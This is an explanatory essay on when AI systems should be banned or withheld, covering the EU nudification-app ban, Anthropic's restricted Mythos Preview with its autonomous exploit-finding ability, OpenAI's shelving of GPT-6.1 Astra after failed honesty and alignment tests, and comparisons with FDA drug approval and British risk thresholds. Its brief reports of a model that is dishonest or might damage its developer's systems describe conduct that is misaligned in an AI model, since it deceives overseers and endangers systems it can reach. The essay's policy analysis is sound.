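# When an AI System Is Too Risky to Deploy: Bans on Uses and Refusal to Release

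## What it means to refuse deployment

Refusing deployment means deciding that an AI system should not be used, either at all or for some purpose, even with every available safeguard. Most AI law and company policy is instead about making systems safer before they reach people. Some critics argue that risk regulation as a whole takes deployment for granted. Governments refuse deployment mostly by banning uses, while developers do so by not releasing a model. Two cases from 2026, one of each kind, have very little in common.

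"Nudification" apps turn an ordinary photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. Since 2 December 2026 nobody may sell such a system, put it into service or use it in the European Union, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. Fines can reach €35 million or, for a company, 7% of its worldwide annual turnover. The risk comes from the app working as intended, not from malfunction, because it produces a convincing nude of a woman who never agreed to one, and a more convincing image does more harm. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, dismissed softer remedies, such as taking images down afterwards or disclosing what they are, as "not nearly enough".

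The other case is Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the AI company Anthropic announced in April 2026. In testing, it could on its own find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws that a software's makers don't yet know about, in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic wrote in the model's system card, the document in which a developer reports its tests, that the same ability serves defenders and attackers. It gave the model only to a small number of partners, for defensive work. The worry was what would happen if anyone had access to this ability, and according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic thought at the time that no existing safeguards were sufficient. Less than three months later, the company released a public model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, with safeguards against hacking and against sensitive biology questions.

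### Risk, and how much of it safeguards leave

Risk combines how likely a harmful event is with how bad it would be, according to *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A mitigation is any measure that lowers the likelihood or severity while the system stays in use. For example, a filter that blocks requests for malware makes harm less likely, and a cap on how much money an AI agent can spend makes the harm smaller. Residual risk is what remains after all planned mitigations are in place.

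Suppose a filter catches 99% of attempts to misuse a model. About one attempt succeeds if people make a hundred a year, but about ten thousand succeed if they make a million. If a single success can shut down a hospital, that filter is not very reassuring. The remaining risk depends on how many attempts people make and how much harm one success can do, as well as on how good the safeguard is.

NIST defines residual risk in two slightly different ways. *Framing Risk* defines it as the "risk remaining after risk treatment", while NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the chapter that lists what organisations should do, defines it as "the sum of all unmitigated risks". Read literally, the second definition could leave out a risk that a company had mitigated badly. The first is safer to use because it includes the risk that remains when a mitigation, such as a filter, only partly works.

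NIST says an organisation can respond to a risk by mitigating, transferring, accepting or avoiding it. Refusing deployment is a way of avoiding it. Insurance transfers a risk by changing who pays, but it doesn't help the person shown in a fake nude. NIST's *Manage*, part of the playbook that accompanies the framework, is therefore right to count transferred risks as residual, along with accepted ones. NIST also points out that being unable to measure a risk doesn't imply that the risk is high or low. A developer without good tests has an unknown residual risk and could easily mistake it for a small one.

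### Four answers an assessment can give

Once somebody has estimated the residual risk, there are four things they can decide.

1. Deploy. The remaining risk is acceptable and the system goes out.
2. Deploy with conditions. Permission holds only for named users or uses, or only while particular safeguards stay on.
3. Forbid this use. The underlying technology may carry on elsewhere, but nobody may put it to this purpose, whatever safeguards they offer.
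4. Withhold the whole system. The developer does not make it available outside the company.

OpenAI withheld a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, cancelling its planned October launch. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*, the model had failed tests of safety and alignment (the match between a model's behaviour and what its developers intend), including tests of honesty. The phrase quoted in the title of Ray (2026), *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, is milder. The hazard came from the model's own behaviour, whereas with Mythos Preview Anthropic was mainly worried about the people who might use it.

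Mythos Preview falls between two of the four answers, the conditional yes and the no. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* names eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and mentions over 40 further organisations with access. Anthropic gave these organisations access under conditions and withheld it from everyone else. This arrangement is usually called restricted release, and whether it counts as a refusal depends on which of these groups is being considered.

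Withholding a model also leaves its developer, a large user, free to keep using it. Anthropic's staff had access to an early version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, well before the public announcement, after a 24-hour review meant to rule out the model damaging the company's own systems. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) described a debate in both companies by November over whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and over whether to train new ones at all. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." That seems plainly right for a model that might misbehave on its own. Internal use is less of a problem when the danger is misuse by outsiders, though someone could still steal the model. A developer can also refuse some uses by its own staff, as OpenAI did when it paused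 some uses of frontier models inside its research clusters after a security incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face.

### What people refuse, and who does the refusing

A refusal can apply to a use, a system built for one purpose, or a general-purpose model. A ban on making sexual images of people without their consent restricts only the people who make them, and removing an app built only for that purpose takes away little else. Withholding a general-purpose model takes away far more, because the model can do thousands of things its developer never individually chose.

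A developer also can't just cut out the dangerous part. According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview is good at hacking because a model that deeply understands complex code can also find the holes in it. But a developer can put safeguards around the model and vary them by customer. By November 2026 Anthropic was selling one underlying model under two names. Anybody could buy Fable 5.2, which has safeguards that block or limit it in risky areas, but only vetted organisations could get Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that the openly sold version scored 74.6% on a benchmark of scientific research tasks and the vetted one 75.3%, a gap of less than a point that Anthropic attributes to tasks where the safeguards intervened. This is only one benchmark, and it measures how much the safeguards reduce performance for legitimate users, not how well they hold up against somebody determined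 to get round them.

The EU's nudification rule makes the same distinction. It bans apps made for undressing people, but plenty of general image generators could produce the same pictures, and banning all of them would be absurd. According to *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026), providers can still put these general systems on the market if they include adequate technical safeguards against such material, such as safe prompt design or abuse detection.

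Several parties can say no, and they don't have the same reach.

The developer can act first and knows the most about the model. But its refusal doesn't bind anyone else, and it can change its mind. Anthropic stated in a footnote that its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, did not require it to withhold Mythos Preview. Anthropic's assessment under that policy had rated catastrophic risk as low. Withholding the model anyway showed caution, but because the decision fell outside the company's written rules, outsiders have little to rely on next time. Employees at frontier AI companies told Mills they feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety.

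A buyer or deployer, the party that uses the system in its own work, can decline it for a particular setting. A hospital, for example, might turn down a diagnostic tool that is legal to sell. NIST observes that organisations developing an AI system often lack information about how others may use it, so sometimes only the deployer can see the problem. NIST's playbook suggests that organisations consider alternatives that involve no automation.

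Regulators can stop a product that its maker is willing to supply. In 2026, US export controls forced Anthropic to tell customers that Claude Mythos 5 was unavailable, and the company restored it to a set of US organisations only after the government approved. New medicines, by contrast, stay off the market until a regulator approves them. Legislatures can forbid a use to everyone in their territory. Minnesota passed its own ban on nudification apps, which lets victims sue the providers (Sunil, 2026, *New Minnesota law bans AI ‘nudification’ apps*). Elon Musk's AI company xAI asked a court to block the law, but the court declined. Courts more often decide whether somebody else's refusal stands than make one themselves, but they can also enforce it. In the EU, individuals can ask a court to enforce the nudification ban without waiting for an authority to act.

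### The "no" in existing frameworks

The NIST framework already has several points at which an organisation can stop. After studying the context of a proposed system, the organisation should know enough to make an "initial go/no-go decision" on whether to design, develop or deploy it. Before deployment, it should demonstrate that the system is safe and that "its residual negative risk does not exceed the risk tolerance", meaning the amount of risk the organisation is ready to bear in pursuit of its goals. The first item under managing risk is to determine whether the system achieves its purpose and "whether its development or deployment should proceed". Once the system is running, somebody must have the responsibility and the means to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" it if it behaves in ways inconsistent with its intended use.

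The strongest wording is in *Framing Risk*. NIST writes that when a system's risks are unacceptable, the organisation should safely stop both developing and deploying it until it can manage those risks well enough. Its examples are cases where "significant negative impacts are imminent", severe harm is already happening, or "catastrophic risks are present".

That wording is stricter than one might expect from a voluntary guide. It covers development as well as deployment, so a company that keeps training a catastrophically risky model without releasing it is not following the guide. It also applies when harm is imminent, not only once harm has occurred. However, "until" makes every such halt provisional, and "should" makes it a recommendation rather than a requirement.

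The bigger gap is that NIST never says where unacceptable begins. The framework, in its own words, "does not prescribe risk tolerance" and leaves that to laws, industry norms and the organisation itself. Two companies could apply it to the same system and reach opposite answers, both of them following it correctly. NIST also warns that trying to eliminate risk entirely can be counterproductive, which is fair enough, but a company that wants to launch will find that sentence as easily as the one about ceasing. (NIST is now revising the whole framework.)

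By contrast, the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, sorts AI systems into tiers by risk. The top tier, unacceptable risk, is a list of prohibited practices, to which lawmakers recently added nudification. Lawmakers chose which practices to prohibit and set fines for violations, so a company cannot defend a prohibited product by arguing that its own tolerance for risk is higher.

### Irreducible harm and wrongful use

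People give two different reasons for refusing to deploy an AI system, and they often confuse them. One is irreducible harm, where the purpose is acceptable but no available safeguard reduces the risk enough. The other is wrongful use, where the purpose itself is wrong, so the system would be objectionable even if it worked perfectly.

One way to tell an objection about irreducible harm from one about wrongful use is to imagine that the system makes no mistakes and every safeguard works. If the objection disappears, it was about irreducible harm. Releasing Mythos Preview with a flawless block on malicious hacking would have been an ordinary product launch, and so would releasing a GPT-6.1 Astra that passed its honesty tests. If the objection remains, it was about wrongful use. Social scoring, in which an authority ranks people by their behaviour and treats them accordingly, is unacceptable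 even when the scores are accurate.

Wrongful use differs from irreducible harm in how much of the product would still be useful with a safeguard in place. A safeguard that reliably stopped the nudification app from undressing people without their consent would stop nearly everything its customers want it for. The same kind of safeguard on Mythos Preview leaves a useful model, and Anthropic went on to sell one. There is still some merit in treating wrongful use as the extreme case of irreducible harm, with the likelihood of harm at 100%, because the app does injure real people and that injury can be counted as a risk like any other.

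The reason for a refusal also determines what could overturn it. A refusal based on irreducible harm should be reviewed when better safeguards or tests become available, since these bear directly on whether the harm is irreducible. They are irrelevant to a ban based on wrongful use. Lifting that kind of ban requires an argument that the purpose is acceptable, and engineers have no special authority on that question.

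Many disputes involve objections both to a system's errors and to what it could do if it worked perfectly. Opponents of live facial recognition by police object that it misidentifies innocent people, and that even a version that made no errors would let the state follow anyone through a city. If they campaign only on error rates, their case will weaken as those rates fall.

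## What the approval of medicines shows

People who want governments to be able to refuse AI systems often point to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which keeps a new medicine off the market until its maker has shown that it works and is safe enough. The FDA has refused many drugs, so there are figures on why it refuses them and how often it later approves them. The comparison fits some AI systems much better than others.

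### How the FDA approves or refuses a drug

The burden of proof is on the company, so the FDA can refuse a drug without showing that it is dangerous. After laboratory and animal tests, the company asks to try the drug on people, usually in three phases. In phase 1, researchers give it to a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, to see what dose they tolerate. In phase 2, they give it to perhaps a few hundred patients to see whether it seems to work. In phase 3, they compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients. More people take the drug only if the earlier results were good enough.

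The company then applies to sell the drug for a specific condition, called the drug's indication. Reviewers weigh benefit against risk for that condition, so a side effect that would lead them to reject a headache pill may be acceptable in a drug for pancreatic cancer. They can approve the drug, approve it with restrictions (on who may prescribe it, for example), or reject it.

When the FDA refuses to approve a drug, it sends the company a "complete response letter". According to IntuitionLabs' *FDA Complete Response Letter Database* (2026), the letter must describe every specific deficiency the agency has found and, when possible, recommend how the company could address it. The company can resubmit, withdraw or, for most drugs other than biological ones, ask for a hearing. If it does nothing for a year, the FDA may treat the application as withdrawn. The agency can also decline to review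 an application at all. According to *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters*, this is rare and usually happens because information is missing.

The FDA approves a drug for specific indications, but American doctors may also prescribe it for conditions the agency never assessed it for, a practice known as off-label use. The company may not promote the drug for those conditions.

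### How often the FDA refuses, and why

*Scientific and Regulatory Reasons for Delay and Denial of FDA Approval* (Sacks, Shamsuddin and Yasinskaya, 2014) examined 302 applications, submitted between October 2000 and September 2012, for drugs with an active ingredient never before sold in the US. The FDA approved 151 of them (50%) at the first attempt and 222 (73.5%) by mid-2013. For the 71 drugs approved on a later attempt, the median delay after the first refusal was 435 days.

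Companies resubmitted 87 of the 151 refused drugs for the same condition, and the FDA approved 71 of those, or 82%. Companies had not resubmitted the other 64 by the time the study ended. Most of the drugs that stayed off the market were therefore unapproved because the company did not reapply, although some of the later applicants had little time to do so.

Of the 151 refused drugs, 89 had weak evidence of benefit and 80 had safety problems, with 41 having both. Only 31.3% of the drugs whose sole problem was benefit were eventually approved, compared with 61.5% of those whose sole problem was safety. A warning label or monitoring programme can sometimes make a risky drug acceptable, but it can't make an ineffective drug work. The FDA also refused 20 drugs that had beaten a placebo, because they compared poorly with the standard treatment.

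Sacks and colleagues also point out that the FDA refuses many drugs because the evidence isn't good enough to tell whether they are safe and effective. An AI developer without good tests can't tell whether its system is safe either, and under the FDA's rules it could not deploy the system.

Safety problems can also emerge after approval. Nicholas Downing and colleagues followed 222 drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010 (a different 222, by coincidence) for a median of 11.7 years. Brennan (2017), in *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds*, reported that 32% had a new safety problem serious enough for the FDA or the maker to act on. The 123 events included 61 boxed warnings, 59 safety communications and only three withdrawals. Problems were more common among drugs approved close to the FDA's deadline or through its accelerated route.

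Trials miss these problems largely because they are small. Most pivotal trials enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to Medical Xpress' *Safety events common for pharmaceuticals and biologics after FDA approval* (2017). Suppose a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000. There is about a 90% chance that no case will appear in a trial of 1,000 people, but if a million people take the drug, about a hundred will be harmed. The system therefore depends on detecting harm after approval and still being able to act on it.

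Until recently, outsiders could read few of the FDA's refusal letters. In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 letters about drugs it had since approved, and in September it added 89 about drugs it had not approved. Fierce Biotech (2026) reported that the agency paused publication in April 2026, after a law firm petitioned on behalf of an unnamed drug company, and resumed in July. Publication has remained irregular. On 12 November Liu (2026), in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*, reported what looked like another pause, but by 2 December the agency had posted two prominent refusals from November.

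The letters show that the FDA often refuses a drug because of how the company makes it. Pharma Manufacturing's *FDA’s CRLs reveal 74% of applications rejected for quality, manufacturing issues* (2025) found that 150 of 202 letters cited problems with quality or manufacturing. Among the 89 letters for unapproved drugs, The FDA Group's *Behind the Rejections* (2025) found that 50 raised problems with factory inspections and only 29 raised clinical ones. These findings differ from those of the 2014 study but don't contradict them, because that study covered only new active ingredients and counted manufacturing faults only when the drug had no problem with safety or benefit. A comparable reason to refuse an AI model might be that its developer's security is too weak to stop somebody stealing it.

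The letters also let outsiders check what companies say when the FDA refuses their drugs. FDA researchers found in 2015 that companies announcing a refusal left out 85% of the agency's concerns about safety and efficacy. When the FDA had asked for a new clinical trial, the companies didn't mention it about 40% of the time. When an AI company withholds its own model, it gives the only public explanation, so there is usually no letter to compare it with.

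Approval can depend heavily on what a trial measures. In one of the two November refusals, the FDA turned down Summit Therapeutics' lung cancer drug ivonescimab. According to Hobbs (2026), in *Watchdog Wednesday*, the company said the agency wanted statistically significant evidence of longer overall survival. Sacks and colleagues had found the same kind of refusal years earlier, where a cancer drug delayed tumour growth but had not been shown to extend lives. Tumour growth was a stand-in for survival, and much of AI testing relies on similar stand-ins. For example, the share of harmful requests that a model refuses on a test set stands in for how much harm people will do with it.

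### Thalidomide

The German company Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and doctors in many countries gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. In September 1960 the American firm Richardson-Merrell applied to sell it in the US, where a drug could go on the market after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, kept finding the application incomplete, and each time the 60 days started again. She had no evidence of birth defects at first. She was worried by thin safety data and then by reports of nerve damage, and she went on to ask whether the drug was safe in pregnancy. By the time the company withdrew its application in March 1962, doctors abroad had linked the drug to missing or shortened limbs in babies, a defect that affected more than 10,000 children worldwide.

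The FDA never formally refused thalidomide. Kelsey asked for proof that the company couldn't supply, and the company withdrew its application. Sacks and colleagues left out applications withdrawn before a decision, so they would not have counted this one. Congress responded in 1962 by requiring companies to prove that a drug is effective as well as safe.

In 1964 Jacob Sheskin, a doctor in Jerusalem, gave thalidomide to leprosy patients as a sedative and found that it cleared up erythema nodosum leprosum, a painful inflammatory complication of the disease. The FDA approved it for that complication in July 1998, under strict conditions. Only registered doctors could prescribe it, and only registered pharmacies could dispense it, with no more than a 28-day supply at a time. Women who could become pregnant had to use contraception and take regular pregnancy tests.

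Thalidomide was as dangerous to a fetus in 1998 as it had been in 1960, but the use, the size of the benefit and the control over who took it had changed. As a sedative for pregnant women, it had a modest benefit and a terrible risk, while leprosy patients had few good alternatives. The FDA had refused the drug for one use, so it could approve another without deciding that Kelsey had been wrong.

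But in Brazil, where leprosy patients kept taking thalidomide under looser supervision than in the United States, doctors continued for decades to find new cases of babies harmed by the drug. Anyone who cites thalidomide as a reason to reopen a ban on an AI system should have to show controls as tight as the American ones.

### When a device fails its own limit

ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, sets out a procedure for residual risk that is still too high. It requires a manufacturer to set criteria for acceptable risk in advance, then reduce risks in a fixed order of preference: first by making the design safer, then by adding protective measures, and only then by giving users warnings and training.

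A company might build software to detect collapsed lungs on X-rays and decide that it must miss no more than one case in 200, but find that it still misses one in 50 despite improvements. Under ISO 14971, the company must first look for further ways to reduce the risk. If none is practicable, it may gather evidence on whether the benefits of the intended use outweigh the remaining risk, as they might in a clinic with no radiologist. If the evidence doesn't show that they do, the company can change the software or narrow its intended use, perhaps to deciding which X-rays a doctor reads first. Otherwise the risk remains unacceptable.

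This is more definite than NIST's framework, because a manufacturer that misses its own limit needs evidence of benefit for a stated use and can't just declare a higher tolerance for risk. But the manufacturer still chooses the limit, and a lax one would allow almost anything. An outside reviewer often checks the choice, which is a large part of why the standard works.

### Where the comparison fits, and where it strains

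The comparison works well for AI systems with one job. The X-ray software has a defined use, a known group of patients and an error rate that researchers can compare with a radiologist's. By May 2024, the FDA had let more than 800 medical devices that use AI onto the market, according to *Certified Safe* (2024), though most went through a lighter route in which the maker shows that its device is similar to an existing one. STAT News' *A Provocative Proposal Asks the FDA to Let Some AI Devices* (2026) describes a plan to let some of these devices skip even this review and be monitored once they are in use instead. The plan seems unlikely to work soon, since the FDA itself has called its market surveillance "inadequate".

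A general-purpose model has no indication, the specific use for which a medicine is approved. People use the same model to write code, draft contracts and ask about a rash, and the balance of benefit and risk differs each time. A regulator would have to assess thousands of uses or make one judgement about all of them. The AI Now Institute (2024), a research group critical of the AI industry, adds that nobody agrees on what would count as efficacy for AI. That is a serious gap, because weak evidence of benefit was the most common reason for refusal in the 2014 study and the hardest to fix. An FDA for AI that tested only safety would leave out the efficacy test that medicines must also pass.

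Models also change after release. Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) observes that a drug is a compound with a known formula, while a model's behavior depends on further training, what users type and which systems it is connected to. The FDA lets makers of AI devices get planned updates approved in advance. That helps when the maker can list the updates, but the developer of a general-purpose model doesn't know what its customers will build.

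Once a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) are free to download, nobody can recall it the way a company recalls a drug. Pills come from a factory and patients use them up, while anyone who has the weights can keep copying them. This seems like a reason to check open models before release, though some people treat it as a reason why drug-style approval can't work for AI.

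The benefits and risks of most drugs are far easier to weigh than those of an AI model, because the patient who agrees to take the drug usually gets the benefit and bears most of the risk. A model can harm people who never agreed to its use, such as patients a hospital can't treat because someone used the model to hack it. The difference is partly one of degree, since drugs can also harm people who didn't agree to take them. Thalidomide harmed unborn children, and overuse of antibiotics breeds resistant bacteria that can infect anyone.

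Drug trials also depend on nobody trying to cause the side effect. A drug that harms one patient in 10,000 will go on harming patients at roughly that rate. But an attacker who finds one request in 10,000 that gets past a model's safeguards can use it again and share it with everyone else, so the trial arithmetic above isn't much help there.

### Proposals for an FDA for AI

The best-known early proposal is *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), by the lawyer Andrew Tutt. It called for a federal agency that would sort algorithms by how dangerous and hard to understand they are, set standards for testing them, and keep the most dangerous off the market until it had approved them. Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, in a criticism included in the AI Now Institute's collection of views on licensing, objected that such an agency would slow innovation and protect big companies from small ones. The proposal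 is also hard to apply because "algorithm" covers nearly all software. Later proposals mostly avoid this problem by covering only the most capable models. Markus Anderljung and colleagues, for example, discussed requiring a licence to deploy a frontier model widely, and potentially to develop one.

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Carson Ezell and Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, thought that simply copying the FDA would suit frontier AI badly. The product is hard to define, its possible harms are deeply uncertain and can spread from one system to another, and many parties are involved in building and using it. They suggested learning from other kinds of AI regulation and improving the tests first. That is sensible, but developers keep releasing models in the meantime. Just Security partly answers the concern about uncertainty. Whether a model can find and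 exploit a software flaw is a fairly objective question, so a regulator could start with hacking and leave the more disputed harms for later.

AI Now was more favourable. It called approval before sale potentially the most powerful stage at which to intervene, and valued the FDA's process both for the information it forces companies to produce and for the products it stops. But its own point about efficacy leads to an objection, because if nobody can define the benefit, an agency has no firm measure of it to weigh against the risk. AI Now also accepts that the FDA's methods might suit only some parts of the AI supply chain.

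*Certified Safe* sets out a fuller design for the largest AI projects, with one approval before large-scale training and another before deployment. The first approval is the weaker of the two, because there is no model to test before training and officials would have to judge a plan. The design also needs an agency with far more expertise than the US has now. The government's AI testing centre has a budget of $15 million. In *Check Before Launch*, Sexton (2026) argues for making systematic assessments mandatory but considers that budget too small to carry them out.

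*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that approval regulation would be constitutional in the US, drawing on aircraft certification and nuclear licensing as well as medicines. Aviation may be the better model for software, because aviation regulators approve a design and then approve the manufacture of copies. Londoño (2026), in *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse*, objects that companies could capture an AI regulator and that politicians could use it to punish firms they dislike, which is a greater danger when the product generates speech.

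The idea came close to official policy in May 2026. Kevin Hassett, a senior White House economic adviser, said that future models should be released only once "they’ve been proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). Within two days, Lyons argued in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* (2026) that mandatory vetting would add little security and do significant harm to innovation and competition. The order that President Trump signed in June expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. A voluntary scheme avoids most of the harms Lyons describes, but it can't bind a developer that doesn't want to take part, as Just Security points out.

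The White House's plan was never much like the FDA. In a leaked draft, the National Security Agency would have tested models in secret. Görgen (2026), in *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*, contrasts this with a civilian regulator that consults on its rules, publishes its evaluations and has to defend its decisions in court. He slightly overstates the FDA's openness, since it began publishing refusals only recently and has often stopped doing so, but his main point holds. Londoño dislikes drug-style approval for AI but reaches a similar conclusion: a formal process at least requires reasons that a company can challenge, while informal pressure on developers doesn't.

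By September, senators were negotiating a bill that would let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). One idea under debate was to let the commerce secretary request proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, 2026, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*). This would put some of the burden of proof on the developer, but only after an official asked for it, whereas a drug company has to produce its proof before it can sell a drug.

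## Deciding how much remaining risk is acceptable

A developer that has to prove its system safe enough needs to know the acceptance threshold, which is the level of residual risk above which the decision-maker refuses deployment. This threshold should exist before anyone tests the system, because a company that has already paid for a model and announced a launch date has a strong incentive to accept whatever risk the tests find.

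Setting a threshold for acceptable risk means deciding which harm counts (deaths, say, or wrongly refused loans), over what period, and whether the limit applies to each person or to everyone together. "One fatal error in five million answers" sounds much smaller than "two deaths a year", but both can describe the same product. The threshold also needs a rule for uncertain estimates and a named body with the power to change it. If the team launching the product can raise the limit the week before launch, the limit does little to constrain them.

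### Four kinds of test

Under an absolute ceiling, the decision-maker refuses any system whose risk exceeds a fixed level, however useful the system is. Everybody gets the same minimum protection, and a company can't get past the limit by promising large benefits to other people. According to *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), published by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, one objection to such limits is that they often push regulators into planning for unrealistic worst cases. A ceiling can also block a system that would save lives. For example, a ceiling of two deaths a year would rule out ambulance dispatch software whose mistakes kill three people a year, even if it would replace human dispatchers whose mistakes kill ten.

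The software passes easily if its risk is compared with that of the present way of doing the task. This comparison suits a hospital or an ambulance service deciding whether to use AI, since refusing it leaves the existing harm in place. But it is hard to choose what to compare the software with. Software that reads X-rays may beat a tired junior doctor, lose to a specialist, and be far better than nothing in a town with no radiologist. Copies of one model can also make the same mistake in every hospital on the same day, whereas human errors differ from one doctor to the next. Some new abilities have no existing equivalent to compare with. Developers of advanced models can compare a new model with those already on the market, but if each launch is allowed to be a little riskier than the last, the risk can climb a long way without any model failing the test.

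A third approach is to weigh benefits against harms. It requires people to state what would be lost by not deploying a system, and it gives them a reason to stop adding safeguards at some point. However, it sets no upper limit, so a large enough benefit can justify almost any risk. It also adds together gains and losses that fall on different people, such as a model's customers and the victims of a cyberattack.

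Finally, a rights-based limit rules out certain treatment of people whatever the benefit. It is the natural test for wrongful uses such as social scoring, and it protects people whom a majority would be willing to sacrifice. But many rights can be infringed slightly as well as severely. Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* (2026), asks how much bias or intrusion on privacy could be an acceptable residual risk, and notes that the Act gives no numerical thresholds for such harms. Nor can a right to life forbid the sale of every product that might kill someone, because that would rule out ambulances. A workable rights-based limit therefore has to specify the treatment it forbids.

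### The British tolerability scheme

HSE sets an upper limit on risk and weighs costs and benefits for risks below it. For risks of death, it also gives numerical boundaries.

For workers, the limit is a yearly risk of death of 1 in 1,000, and HSE would accept more only in unusual cases. For members of the public who have to bear a risk for the sake of society as a whole, the limit is 1 in 10,000. A yearly risk of 1 in a million is broadly acceptable for both groups. Below that level, HSE would not usually ask for further precautions, although employers must still take any that are reasonably practicable.

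Between those boundaries, a risk is tolerable only if the employer makes it "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The employer has to keep adding precautions until the next one would cost grossly more than the reduction in risk is worth. A factory whose workers face a yearly risk of 1 in 50,000 is well under the ceiling, but it still has to fit a cheap guard that would halve the risk. Some British laws use "so far as is reasonably practicable" instead, and HSE applies the same tests to both.

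In practice, HSE first expects employers to follow established good practice, whatever the estimated risk. This approach is harder to apply to AI because much of the good practice is still unsettled.

HSE has a separate criterion for mass accidents. It considers the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people at a single major industrial site intolerable if the estimated frequency is more than 1 in 5,000 a year. An accident that killed exactly 50 people once every 5,000 years would average one death a century, so HSE is much less tolerant of people dying together than of the same number dying one at a time. The criterion comes from a study of the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. Ministers judged the risk there just tolerable after improvements, so the criterion reflects a political judgement about one place. HSE warns that it may not be valid for very different risks,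 such as a burst dam, and applying it to AI would likewise extend it beyond the kind of risk it was based on.

HSE also calls all these figures guidelines and admits that they seldom decide a case. Death rates in most industries are well below the limits. In construction, for example, about 1 worker in 21,000 died in 1999/2000. Public concern often matters more than the numbers. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, Britain introduced licences for companies that run adventure activities, even though the historical risk of death was low.

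HSE's lesser-known limit for new homes near chemical plants may be its most useful figure for AI. HSE generally advises against building these homes if the residents' yearly risk of death would exceed 10 in a million, a tenth of the ordinary limit for the public. The limit is stricter because refusing permission for homes that don't exist yet costs relatively little, while making existing homes safer is expensive. By the same reasoning, a regulator could set a stricter limit for an unreleased model than for one that millions of people already rely on.

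Sometimes no precaution brings the risk down far enough. Britain banned 2-naphthylamine in 1967 because it is a potent carcinogen that turns straight from solid to vapour, which makes exposure very hard to control. HSE says such bans are relatively rare. It kept this one partly because industry had alternatives, so the effort of controlling the chemical would have been disproportionate. The framework is older than the 2001 document, which takes its limit for workers from earlier HSE work on nuclear power stations. In 2025 HSE said it was republishing the framework and did not intend to change its principles.

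### An invented example: a health chatbot

Suppose a chatbot answers 10 million health questions a year and makes a fatal error in one of every 5 million answers, causing two deaths a year. Safeguards that prevent 80% of these errors would reduce that to 0.4 deaths a year, or two every five years. The table applies the four tests to this example, each with an invented assumption.

| Test | Assumption | No safeguards (2 deaths a year) | Safeguards (0.4 deaths a year) |
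|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute ceiling | The limit is 1 in 10,000 a year, and it must protect a patient who asks 1,000 questions a year | Refuse: the patient's risk is 1 in 5,000 | Allow: the risk is 1 in 25,000 |
| Comparison | Callers would otherwise use a nurse phone line that makes one fatal error in 10 million calls | Refuse: two deaths instead of one | Allow: 0.4 deaths instead of one |
| Benefits against harms | The chatbot saves three lives a year by sending people to hospital in time, or 2.5 with safeguards, which make it less helpful | A net gain of one life, but worse than the version with safeguards | Allow: a net gain of 2.1 lives |
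| Rights-based limit | The provider knows that nearly all the fatal errors affect speakers of one minority language, and offers them the service anyway | Refuse | Refuse |

The safeguards change the answer under the ceiling and the comparison, but not under the rights-based limit, because the objection there is to knowingly giving one group a more dangerous service. That objection would no longer apply if the errors fell evenly on users who knew the risks.

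The results depend heavily on the assumptions. If 2 million people share the 10 million questions equally, each person's yearly risk is 1 in a million even without safeguards, which is about the level considered broadly acceptable under HSE's guideline. The chatbot without safeguards exceeds the ceiling only because the ceiling applies to the heaviest users as well as the average user. The heaviest users are often the sickest, and their questions are probably more dangerous than most. The comparison also changes if many users would otherwise have asked nobody.

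If use of the chatbot grows to 50 million questions a year, it will again cause two deaths a year, even with all the safeguards working as before. The comparison still favours the chatbot because the risk per answer hasn't changed, but the chatbot would exceed a limit on total deaths.

### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act sets its limit on residual risk in words, not as a number. The limit applies to high-risk systems, such as software that sifts job applications or helps to run a power grid. The current text of the European Commission's *Article 9* requires providers to manage risk so that the residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk, "is judged to be acceptable". The article doesn't specify who judges, but the provider will normally do so first because it runs the risk management system. The provider must also test the AI system against "prior defined metrics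 and probabilistic thresholds", so it has to choose these before it sees the results.

The Commission's original 2021 proposal was stricter, requiring providers to reduce risks "as far as possible" through design and development. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) called this unworkable. A provider can always add another safeguard, and the wording set no stopping point and left no room to consider cost.

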